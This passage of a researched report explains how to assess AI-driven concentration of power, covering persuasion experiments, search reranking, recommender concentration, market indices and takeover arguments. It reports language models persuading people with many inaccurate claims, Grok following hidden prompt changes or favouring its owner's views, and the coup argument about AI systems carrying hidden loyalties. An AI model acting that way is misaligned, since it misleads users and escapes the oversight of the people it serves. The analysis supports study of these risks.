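| Average distance from now | | 4 | 7.5 |

The site's performative power is 7.5 minutes, the larger of the two averages. The measure counts movement in either direction, so it includes the 15-minute changes in Ana's and Cem's viewing under Change B. Comparing average viewing time before and after Change B would show no effect, because total viewing stays at 40 minutes.

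An assessor has to choose which users, changes and outcome to consider, and the result applies only to those choices. For example, a firm might have great power over what video makers produce for its site but little over how viewers vote. The assessor does not need to know the firm's objective or whether the firm has ever used its power.

A randomised experiment gives a lower bound on performative power, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in the average and because the firm could make other, larger changes. By this reasoning, the 0.12 standard deviation shift that Gauthier and colleagues found on X is a minimum estimate of the company's power over the opinions of people like those who switched the ranking on.

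The measure also helps identify which firms have a reason to change their users. Hardt and colleagues show that a firm with little performative power can do no better than predict what people already want. A firm with a lot of this power can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or more profitable. This is the incentive described earlier for systems that earn rewards over weeks.

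Users' ability to leave can limit an owner's influence. In Hardt and colleagues' model, a monopoly has the most performative power, particularly if it can treat each user differently. Competition and outside options reduce that power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes. The students who would have paid for everyone to quit TikTok stayed because others stayed. Users can switch assistants more easily because their friends don't have to switch too, but they have no reason to switch if they don't notice that the answers have changed.

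### Rearranging search results

The first large test of the measure on a working service came from a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for moving rival shopping-comparison services down its search results while showing its own in prominent boxes. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when it moves down the page.

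In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this influence without Google's help. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results page for each search, in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw it. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms. Over five months, 85 people made 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

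When the extension swapped the first two results, the share of clicks going to Google's original first choice fell from 43% to 24%.

| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the original first result |
|---|---|
| Moved down one place | 44% |
| Moved down two places | More than 50% |
| Shopping box shown instead of hidden | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box shown | 44% |
| Moved down one place, with advertisements and shopping box shown | 66% |

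The last three rows cover only searches for which Google normally displays a shopping box, about 3% of the total. In the full sample, moving the first result down two places reduced its click rate by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over clicks on that result was at least 0.27.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, but Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than other results did, so relevance still mattered. The owner can therefore redirect a large share of attention but not control it completely.

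The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so they may not be typical, but the Commission had reported a loss of similar size in the United Kingdom for a move of two places. Nobody in the test round seemed to notice the changes. An earlier experiment on Bing, which also featured in the Google case, had to stop after a week because it made the search results noticeably worse. Small changes may therefore give an owner more lasting power than crude ones.

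An effect on what people click is also weak evidence of an effect on their beliefs. Someone who buys a kettle from the second shop instead of the first probably hasn't changed her mind about anything.

### How far an assistant can move opinions

Assistants can try to change minds directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, published in *Science* later that year) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

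The average version moved people by 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than a 200-word message by the same model. The researchers also measured what made the models more persuasive and how the accuracy of their claims changed.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 points | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% instead of 78% |
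| Newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently | +3.5 points | 12.5 percentage points fewer |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of 12 draft replies, on open models | +2.3 points | 2.2 percentage points fewer |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.6 points | More, among models that had the same later training |
| Personal information about the user | +0.4 points | Not given |

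Personal information had only a small effect, which counts against the common fear that assistants will persuade mainly by exploiting what they know about each user. The models persuaded people by supplying many factual claims, and the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce more false ones. In the most persuasive combination of settings, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims were probably a by-product, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

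Training choices affected persuasiveness more than model size did, which favours the developers who make those choices. But the software that picked the best draft raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as an earlier GPT-4o. A group without a leading model could therefore build a persuasive system, although it would still have to find people willing to talk to it.

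In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues found that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that here too the models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing ones.

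### Against expert persuaders

A nine-point shift would matter less if any good campaigner could produce it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six commercial models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 typed conversations. In most of the human groups, the best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Shift towards the persuader's position |
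|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after eight hours of coaching against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 points |

The last row explains most of the gap. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its replies, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up, and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

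The study also provides the figure needed for the road-tax calculation. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some of that 48% would probably have changed their answers without any persuasion.

In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence. This shows that the AI can affect behaviour, but giving away part of a pound is much easier than changing a vote.

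Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people after five to ten months.

| | Immediately | After 5 to 10 months | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

The one-third figure in the road-tax example is therefore reasonable for a vote a month away. For a vote ten months away, the AI's 14% would be a better guide, leaving 42,000 of the 300,000 extra supporters. The effect on donations had disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers offered people a new bonus. All these figures were measured after one or a few conversations. People talk to assistants every week, and no one knows whether repeated conversations would renew the effect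 or people would get used to them.

The requirement to listen, a common objection to studies with paid participants, does not explain the whole effect in these experiments. Participants had to complete only two exchanges and usually continued for six or seven. But they had signed up for a study, and according to both papers, probably few people would hold long, fact-filled political discussions in their own time. This affects the number of people exposed more than the effect on each person, so an assessor should count people who have such conversations, not everyone with an account.

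### Suggestions that become the user's own words

Writing assistants partly avoid this limit because people use them to finish a message rather than to hear an argument. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided, while the others received suggestions from GPT-3, an older language model, which the researchers had set to favour one side.

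People shown writing suggestions that praised social media were about twice as likely to argue in its favour as those who wrote unaided. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those shown the suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction. The convenience of accepting suggestions does not explain the whole effect, because participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, and those who spent four to six minutes on the task were also influenced.

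Few participants noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced. Only 30% said so when the suggestions contradicted their views, and only 10% when the suggestions agreed with them. The study used a topic on which views are not deeply entrenched and measured opinions in the same session, so the effect could be weaker on other topics and may not last.

A larger study by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, covered more divisive subjects, including the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). It had 2,582 participants, according to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. The news aggregator Particle.news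 reports a shift of about half a point on a five-point scale in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. That would be large, so the figure is worth checking in the paper.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings about bias did not stop the suggestions from shifting people's opinions, and that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves.

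Warnings seem to work better when an assistant is openly arguing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to persuade 2,144 Americans to accept mainstream economists' views. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party. An owner with a reputation for partisanship might therefore lose influence in open debate while keeping it in autocomplete.

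### Whether rivals cancel out

If two election campaigns use equally persuasive AI systems to reach the same voters, much of the effect should cancel out, and each campaign will have less influence than the experiments suggest. The benefit may even go to small charities and activists who could never afford professional canvassers.

The supplier's influence does not cancel out this way. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company whose model serves both sides can decide which positions the model will argue for. Suppose the model moves voters 3 points when it argues for the road tax but only 2 when it argues against it, because its developer has made it more cautious about opposing the tax. If both campaigns use it equally, the tax gains 1 point. Neither campaign chose that result or could easily detect it.

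Competition between companies could offset a slant in one company's model if rival models leaned in different directions, but not if several models leaned the same way, perhaps because they learned from similar text. An assessor should therefore test the main assistants on the same questions before assuming that their effects balance out.

### Cases of steering

How much influence an owner has is a separate question from whether the owner has used it. A change in a model's output can come from an order, a mistake, or the model responding to something new. Showing that the owner intended the change requires evidence about people's decisions, such as instructions, approvals or testimony.

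Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic looked for signs of steering on X in *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election* (2024). They compared Elon Musk's account with those of other prominent users, searched for a date when engagement changed abruptly, and found one around 13 July 2024. Afterwards, Musk's posts received about 138% more views and 238% more reposts than before, larger increases than the other accounts had. Republican-leaning accounts also gained more views than Democratic-leaning ones, but not more likes or reposts.

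On 13 July a gunman shot at Donald Trump, and Musk endorsed him the same day. Interest in Musk's posts would have risen even if X had not changed its software. The comparison with other accounts makes a general rise in political interest a less convincing explanation, but no other account belonged to X's owner, who had just endorsed a candidate. The study is good evidence that attention to his posts jumped, but it is weak evidence that X changed its ranking and does not show that anyone ordered a change.

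Platformer reported that Twitter built a special system to promote Musk's tweets. This report is stronger evidence of his intent than X's general slant, which, as Gauthier and colleagues note, existed before he bought the company.

Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI, is a more direct case because several incidents involved its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. All the explanations below came from xAI.

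| Date | What Grok did | xAI's explanation | What it proves about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | An employee added it without approval | Someone meant to protect the two men; nothing shows that Musk asked for it |
| May 2025 | Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions | Someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt | Someone meant to change its answers on a political topic; xAI did not name the person or give a motive |
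| July 2025 | Praised Hitler and made antisemitic remarks | A code update made it echo extremist posts by X users | xAI had wanted a blunter assistant; nothing shows that it wanted these remarks |
| July 2025 | Looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions | The model had inferred that it should match the company's views | If true, nobody needed to intend it |

The first two incidents are the best public evidence that an owner can steer an assistant. A few sentences in a prompt changed the answers that a very large number of people received, without any retraining. Users discovered both changes quickly, which shows a limit to this influence. But those changes were clumsy, and subtle ones are less likely to become public, however common they are.

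After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts. This helps outsiders, but it isn't enough. As the last row shows, a model can favour its owner without being instructed to, because of its training or what it finds when it searches.

Governments can steer assistants through what they buy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that models should not favour. The White House budget office issued guidance on applying the order that December.

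The order states the government's intent to influence the models it buys. Supporters can say that the aim is to remove a slant, while critics can reply that a government that defines neutrality is choosing its own slant. The order does not prove that the government intends to change what the public reads, since it covers federal purchases and not consumer products. A developer might still adjust one model for all its customers because maintaining two costs more. To show that this had happened, researchers would have to compare the model's answers to the public before and after the order and rule out other reasons for any change.

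Outsiders can prepare for such comparisons by asking each major assistant the same political questions every day and keeping the answers. If an assistant supports a policy in about half its answers, chance alone can move that share by up to 14 percentage points between two days with 100 answers a day (at the 95% level), but only by about 4 points with 1,000. When investigators see a larger sudden shift, they can ask the company what it changed on that date, who approved the change and what reason they gave.

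## Judging whether AI concentrates economic and political power

An AI system's owner who can steer users has more influence if those users have no alternatives. AI could take away alternatives where creators compete for attention, companies compete for customers, or citizens bargain with their governments. Concentration can rise at one of these levels while it falls at another. For instance, a video service could spread its viewers over more films and still drive every other service out of business.

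### How unequally creators share attention

The Gini coefficient is the usual measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything.

Gini = sum of the differences between all pairs ÷ (number of creators × total)

Suppose five creators share 100,000 views.

| Feed | Views in thousands | Sum of differences | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
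| Fairly even | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 100 | 100 ÷ (5 × 100) = 0.20 |
| Concentrated | 2, 3, 5, 10, 80 | 326 | 326 ÷ (5 × 100) = 0.65 |
| Fairly even, plus five newcomers with no views | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 600 | 600 ÷ (10 × 100) = 0.60 |

In the last row, the Gini coefficient triples even though no established creator has lost a viewer. AI tools that help more people publish could have the same effect on a real platform, so a rising coefficient needs checking against the number of creators. The coefficient also doesn't measure turnover, so it is the same whether a different creator gets the 80,000 views each month or the same creator always does.

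Attention becomes unequal partly through cumulative advantage, in which early success brings further success. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every new listener downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After thousands of listeners, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, so there is a 50% chance that one song has at least three-quarters of the downloads. Which song leads depends only on luck in the first few choices.

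Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested this on real listeners in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could hear and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started from the same point and kept separate download counts, so the researchers could observe the same market develop eight times.

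All eight worlds had a higher Gini coefficient than the group that chose without seeing the counts, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. In a second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid, and both inequality and unpredictability increased.

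Music Lab's second experiment is a fair model of the simplest recommender, one that lists the most popular items first, although it used no AI. It shows that ranking by popularity can create hits as well as identify them. But listeners did not receive personal recommendations, which could send each of them to a different song.

### Wider choice and narrower demand

Researchers have since simulated personal recommendations to test whether they spread or concentrate demand. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 Americans. For two simulated years, shoppers either followed a recommendation or chose for themselves, and each month the algorithm retrained on their purchases. The next table compares shoppers who always followed recommendations with those who never did,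 for the two algorithms that differed most.

| Algorithm | Inequality within each shopper's purchases | Diversity of all purchases together | Similarity between shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 11% lower | 28% lower | 110% higher |
| NeuMF | 35% lower | About the same | Up to 33% lower |

The recommendation algorithm LightGCN recommended almost nothing outside the 20 most popular products, so each person bought a wider variety of products but shoppers' purchases became more alike. NeuMF, the most accurate of the algorithms, avoided this, so concentration depends on how the recommender is designed.

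Here, "more varied" means only that a shopper spread purchases more evenly across the products that person had bought. The study measured this with a Gini coefficient, where lower means more even. Someone who buys coffee five times and four other products once each has a Gini of 0.36, while someone who buys only coffee and tea, twice each, has a Gini of 0 and so counts as more diverse despite buying fewer different products.

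The same group revised its conclusion in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), which added listening records from the music site Last.fm. On the Amazon data, one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient of total demand from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, but the change on Last.fm was mild. The paper also tracked shoppers month by month and found that individual diversity fell steadily under every algorithm, so the apparent gain in individual diversity came from comparing different groups at the end.

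That decline is weak evidence against recommenders because it occurred at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero. The simulated shoppers' habits may explain it, since 80% of the products they considered on their own were already popular or among their past favourites.

In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to restaurants and other food venues in four American cities. They used phone data on thousands of residents' daily movements to simulate what would happen if software suggested where each person ate, within a realistic distance and each venue's capacity. After almost three simulated years, at least a fifth of the venues had no visits from these residents, whichever algorithm made the suggestions. Retraining the software weekly caused more than half of the loss, which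 was greatest in poorer and quieter neighbourhoods.

A venue that loses its simulated visitors may still be open, because the simulation didn't change anyone else's visits. Part of the result is also built into the model, because its software learns only from recent visits and so can't recommend a place that has had none. But a real recommender trained the same way would have the same flaw. Weng and colleagues found that moving less popular venues up the list more than halved the loss and reduced accuracy only modestly.

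The best evidence from a working service suggests that better recommendations make consumption less concentrated. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.6 million Netflix subscribers between February and April 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement made over 60 days. The improvements increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, though the least popular titles hardly gained.

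The paper's explanation is that a recommender recommends hits when it has too little data about other titles. As it improves, it can predict who would enjoy a moderately popular film, but it still has too little data about films that few people have watched. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a related study of Netflix, estimates that recommending the most popular titles would cut engagement by 12% and make viewing less diverse.

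Netflix employed everyone who wrote the 2026 paper. The experiment also compared a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't establish what would happen without one. It covered too few subscribers for too short a time to affect which films studios make. Still, because it randomised real viewers on a very large scale, it provides stronger evidence that better recommendations need not favour hits than any simulation does. An earlier field experiment on Spotify, which Weng and colleagues cite, also found the reverse of the pattern in most simulations. Each listener's choices narrowed, while choices across all listeners became more diverse.

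Concentration of views matters to creators mainly because it affects what they earn. Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2025), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, examined earnings on Patreon, a site where fans pay creators whom they have usually discovered elsewhere. They described the highest earnings by a power law, in which the number of creators falls at a steady rate as earnings rise:

share of top creators who earn at least k times a given amount = 1 ÷ k^(α − 1)

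A lower α means more inequality. For creators who found their audience on Instagram, α fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. With that change, for every 1,000 creators who earn at least some high amount, the number who earn at least ten times that amount rises from about 79 to about 145. Earnings also became more unequal among creators who found their audience on YouTube, Twitch and Facebook.

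This fits the view that recommendations concentrate income, but Strauss and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the effect of ranking from changes in who uses Patreon or how readily fans pay. They also had to estimate many large earners' incomes because these creators often hide them.

AI assistants can also be judged by which websites they send readers to. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) recorded the sources that four AI search tools cited in early 2026 on subjects such as telecommunications and sporting goods. The average Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, ranged from 0.67 for Perplexity to 0.78 for Google's AI Mode. A few websites receive most of the citations, but to show that AI made the distribution more unequal, an assessor would need the Gini coefficient of ordinary search results for the same questions.

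### From popular products to powerful firms

Concentrated demand can give sellers power over prices. *Artificial intelligence recommendations* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2024) reviews simulations in which recommenders turned some products into "superstars" and sellers raised their prices by up to 16%. Shoppers still tended to be better off, by as much as 6%, because they found more suitable products with less searching. When the platform recommended the same products to everyone, prices fell, but shoppers lost more from poorer matches than they saved. An assessor who finds rising concentration therefore still has to show that it causes harm.

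For firms, the standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI):

HHI = sum of the squared market shares, in percent

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 and ten equal firms score 10 × 10² = 1,000. The 2023 United States merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

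The arithmetic is easy, but the answer depends on what counts as the market. The following shares are invented.

| Market | Shares | HHI | Equivalent equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | A 60%, B 20%, C 10%, D 10% | 4,200 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot conversations and AI answers on search pages | A 30%, B 55%, C 5%, D 10% | 4,050 | 2.5 |
| Models sold to businesses, with D's open-weight model counted as D's | A 30%, B 25%, C 15%, D 30% | 2,650 | 3.8 |
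| The same sales, with D's model counted under the ten companies that run it | A 30%, B 25%, C 15%, ten others 3% each | 1,840 | 5.4 |
| Chips for training models | E 85%, F 10%, G 5% | 7,350 | 1.4 |

The first two rows have nearly the same index but different leaders. Company B owns a search engine, so including search more than doubles its share. A regulator worried about A would choose the first definition, and A's lawyers would choose the second. The better definition depends on whether users would switch to a search page if A's chatbot got worse. If they would, chatbots and search belong in one market.

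The third and fourth rows differ only in whether they credit an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to D or to the ten companies that run it. Those companies compete on price, so the fourth row is the right one for questions about prices. But all ten may pass on the same political slant or the same errors, so the third row is better for questions about those. The last row matters because every company in the rows above it may depend on one supplier, which looking only at the products users see would miss.

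Shares can also be hard to compare. Some companies publish weekly users, some monthly users, and some annual revenue projected from one strong month. A person who uses three assistants is also counted as a user of each. An assessor should measure every company in the same unit over the same month. Time spent or money paid is usually a better unit than the number of accounts.

### What protects a leading firm and what threatens it

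A high index matters less if customers can easily leave or rivals can easily enter. Leading AI companies have advantages that make both harder. Training a top model requires large numbers of scarce chips. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) adds that a few cloud companies control much of the computing needed to run one.

Data can favour a large firm too. If the explanation of the Netflix result is right, a new service with fewer viewers would have less data about each film and would recommend hits more often. Having more data could then help the largest service spread attention among films while also drawing customers away from its rivals. But each addition of data usually helps less than the last, and hits are not hard to recommend, so a smaller rival might still recommend films well enough to compete.

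Distribution may be the most durable advantage. About 80% of the nearly 97 billion hours people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026 came from its recommendations, according to Aridor and colleagues, though some of those people would have found the same titles anyway. A company that already has people's attention can offer them a new product at almost no cost. For example, the owner of a search engine can put its assistant above the results, while a rival with an equally good assistant would have to persuade people to go somewhere new.

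Open-weight models are the main threat to the leaders. By March 2026, some performed nearly as well as the best closed models, according to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. A country or a group of companies with enough computing power can adapt such a model and run it on its own machines, where no developer can cut off access or alter the answers. In a group, one capable member can adapt the model for the others.

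They describe three limits to this protection. The chips still come from a supply chain with few companies. Developers of closed models offer support and contractual guarantees that cautious buyers prefer. And a coalition that adapts a model still has to agree on whose values to build into it.

To measure the pressure from open models, one can record when a closed model first reaches a given score on a test and how many months pass before an open one matches it. The same delay can mean different things, however:

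closed model's lead = 2^(delay ÷ time for performance to double)

If open models are four months behind closed ones and the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every two years, closed models can complete tasks that are only 12% longer. If that length doubles every four months, they can complete tasks twice as long. The importance of this lead depends on the use. Most people who want a letter rewritten do not need the best model, while a laboratory designing its next chip might pay a great deal for a short lead. Open models could therefore keep everyday assistants competitive and leave the most valuable uses to a few firms.

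Falling prices are also an ambiguous sign of competition. Suppose a company cuts its price from $10 to $2 while the cost of providing the service falls from $5 to $1. Customers gain, but the company still keeps half of what they pay. Better evidence would be prices that fall soon after a rival releases a similar model, or large customers that regularly change suppliers.

### Why governments might stop needing people

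Political power needs a different measure, because a citizen can't choose a rival government the way a customer chooses a rival shop. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known argument that AI will concentrate political power, holds that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to run them. Employers need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs need people to sing them. People also have influence through voting and consumer choice, but those in charge respect the results partly because people are useful to them.

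In this account, people can lose power without anyone planning a takeover or any AI system rebelling. Each company or ministry replaces people when a machine is cheaper or better, and those that refuse become less competitive. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to act on what people want. Losing influence in one area can also make it harder for people to protect their interests in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

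Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues apply the argument to democratic institutions. Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government is funded by oil or other natural resources instead of broad taxation. Such governments have tended to be less accountable to their citizens. AI could have a similar effect if most income went to the owners of machines and the state drew its revenue from those owners. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about whether oil weakens democracy or weak democracies come to rely on oil. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one.

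The paper also describes ways in which citizens could lose influence while still formally having a vote.

- Floods of plausible AI-written comments and appeals could overwhelm the officials who have to read them. Activists did something similar without AI after the 2020 election, when they sent so many records requests that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections.
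- Officials could base decisions on a system whose stated reasons may not be its real ones, and a person who lost a benefit would have nothing solid to appeal against.
- A government that buys a model also gets the developer's rules about what the model may say or do. If it cannot change them, a company has made choices that voters never approved.

Each of these is easier to test than disempowerment as a whole. A researcher could count how many appeals an agency decides on time, measure how often a court can establish why an application failed, or list which of a model's rules a ministry can change. The paper says that all the risks it describes are already visible to some degree. But for the broadest risk, it relies mostly on history and the direction of automation, and it acknowledges that autonomous military systems are still largely in development.

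### Seizing power without many helpers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned with a sudden and deliberate seizure of power. A would-be dictator has always needed help from many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, warn others or change sides. If AI systems could do their work, a small group could act without them. The authors describe three developments that would make this more likely:

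1. A head of state or a company's chief executive replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person alone.
2. Someone builds a hidden loyalty into systems that other institutions then adopt, such as those of an army.
3. A few people have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning strategy.

The argument and *Gradual Disempowerment* share the premise that people's ability to refuse protects everyone else. In the delegation experiments described earlier, language models refused dishonest instructions less often than people did, which offers some support on a small scale. But developers can train models to refuse particular requests.

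The next table marks how much support each premise has.

| Premise | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers who need people's work and taxes tend to be more accountable | Observed, but the cause is in dispute | History of taxation, conscription and oil states |
| Large seizures of power have needed many helpers | Observed | Past coups, some of which failed when soldiers refused |
| Owners can insert instructions that protect particular people | Observed | Instruction that told Grok to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump |
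| A hidden loyalty could survive checks by an army or a ministry | Inferred | Grok's users found its instruction quickly, but a trained loyalty might be harder to find |
| Loss of influence in one sphere spreads to the others | Inferred | Past links between wealth and political influence |
| AI will replace most of the workers, officials and soldiers on whom states depend | Forecast | Expected progress in AI and robotics |
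| One group will have a decisive lead in AI | Forecast | Expected speed of progress and secrecy about it |
| Laws, courts and elections will not adapt in time | Forecast | Judgement about institutions |

Each argument depends on at least one forecast being right, so nobody should present either as a finding. The arguments can still be reasonable, because nobody can observe a future loss of power, and waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

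### The case for expecting slower change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reply to forecasts of this kind by comparing AI with electricity and the computer, which transformed society over decades. Before a better model can change an industry, people have to build useful products from it, and organisations then have to rearrange their work, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. In hospitals and other places where errors can kill, rules and caution slow adoption further.

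Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system can do only what people give it the access and authority to do, and organisations have commercial and legal reasons to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of people's future work to be directing and checking AI. If so, institutions will still need people, though for different tasks. Farm machinery eliminated most agricultural jobs in rich countries without ending citizens' influence, because people moved to work that machines could not do.

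Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that a government that fears dangerous AI might allow only a few licensed companies to build it, which would create the small group with exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient and leave the technology widely available.

Slow adoption answers some of these worries better than others. It would give legislators decades to tax machines or strengthen labour law, but the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could continue at any speed. A coup does not require AI to spread through the whole economy, since control of one army or security service might be enough. The strongest answer to the coup argument is therefore that armed forces will not hand over command to systems they cannot check, but whether they do depends on decisions governments have yet to make.

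The farm comparison holds only if there is other work that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect there will be, while Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually take over that work too. This is the two sides' main disagreement, and evidence about which jobs displaced workers find next would help settle it.

### What to watch

The indicators below could reveal a trend before anyone settles these arguments. Each needs a fixed definition before the first measurement. Otherwise, a company or its critics can redefine the market after seeing the result.

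| Indicator | Sign of rising concentration | Sign of falling concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views or income going to the top 1% of creators | It grows, and the same people stay at the top | It shrinks, or newcomers often replace leaders |
| Share of established products or venues that nobody chooses any more | It grows after the recommender retrains | It stays level or shrinks |
| HHI for chips, cloud computing, models and finished products, each measured separately | Any of them rises for several years | All are stable or falling |
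| Delay before open-weight models match closed ones on valuable tasks | The closed models' lead widens | The lead narrows, and customers switch |
| Share of national income paid to workers | It falls where firms adopt AI most heavily | It holds steady as AI spreads |
| Share of public revenue from taxes on ordinary people's work | It falls, and governments rely on a few AI firms | Revenue stays broadly based |
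| Public services that could change their AI supplier within a year | Few have tested a replacement | Most have tested one |
| Control of AI in armed forces and security agencies | One person can change what the systems obey | Several independent bodies must approve changes |

Labour's share of income can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as weaker trade unions or higher rents, so the comparison should be between industries that adopted AI early and similar ones that adopted it late. No trend is needed to act on the last two rows. A legislature can ask this year who can change the instructions of a system that the police or the army uses, and whether anyone else would find out if they did.

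## Estimating the risk of system-wide failure

Companies that compete for the same customers may all rely on one chip maker, cloud provider or AI model. If that supplier fails, they fail together, even if their market looked competitive. An assessor can estimate this risk in five steps.

1. Map dependencies: list the decisions or services that matter, the AI system behind each one, and that system's own suppliers.
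2. Find shared components: mark every model, dataset, vendor or data centre on which several organisations rely.
3. Estimate how errors correlate: measure how often the systems fail on the same cases or at the same time.
4. Trace feedback: find out whether one system's mistakes become another's input, or its own later training data.
5. Stress-test: remove or corrupt a shared component and observe how far the damage spreads.

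The map has to include the suppliers' own suppliers. Suppose a hospital pays for two AI services that read scans, and each is down on 1% of days. If the outages are independent, both services will be down together about one day in 27 years. But if both rent computers from the same cloud company, and its faults cause half of each service's outages, they will be down together nearly two days a year.

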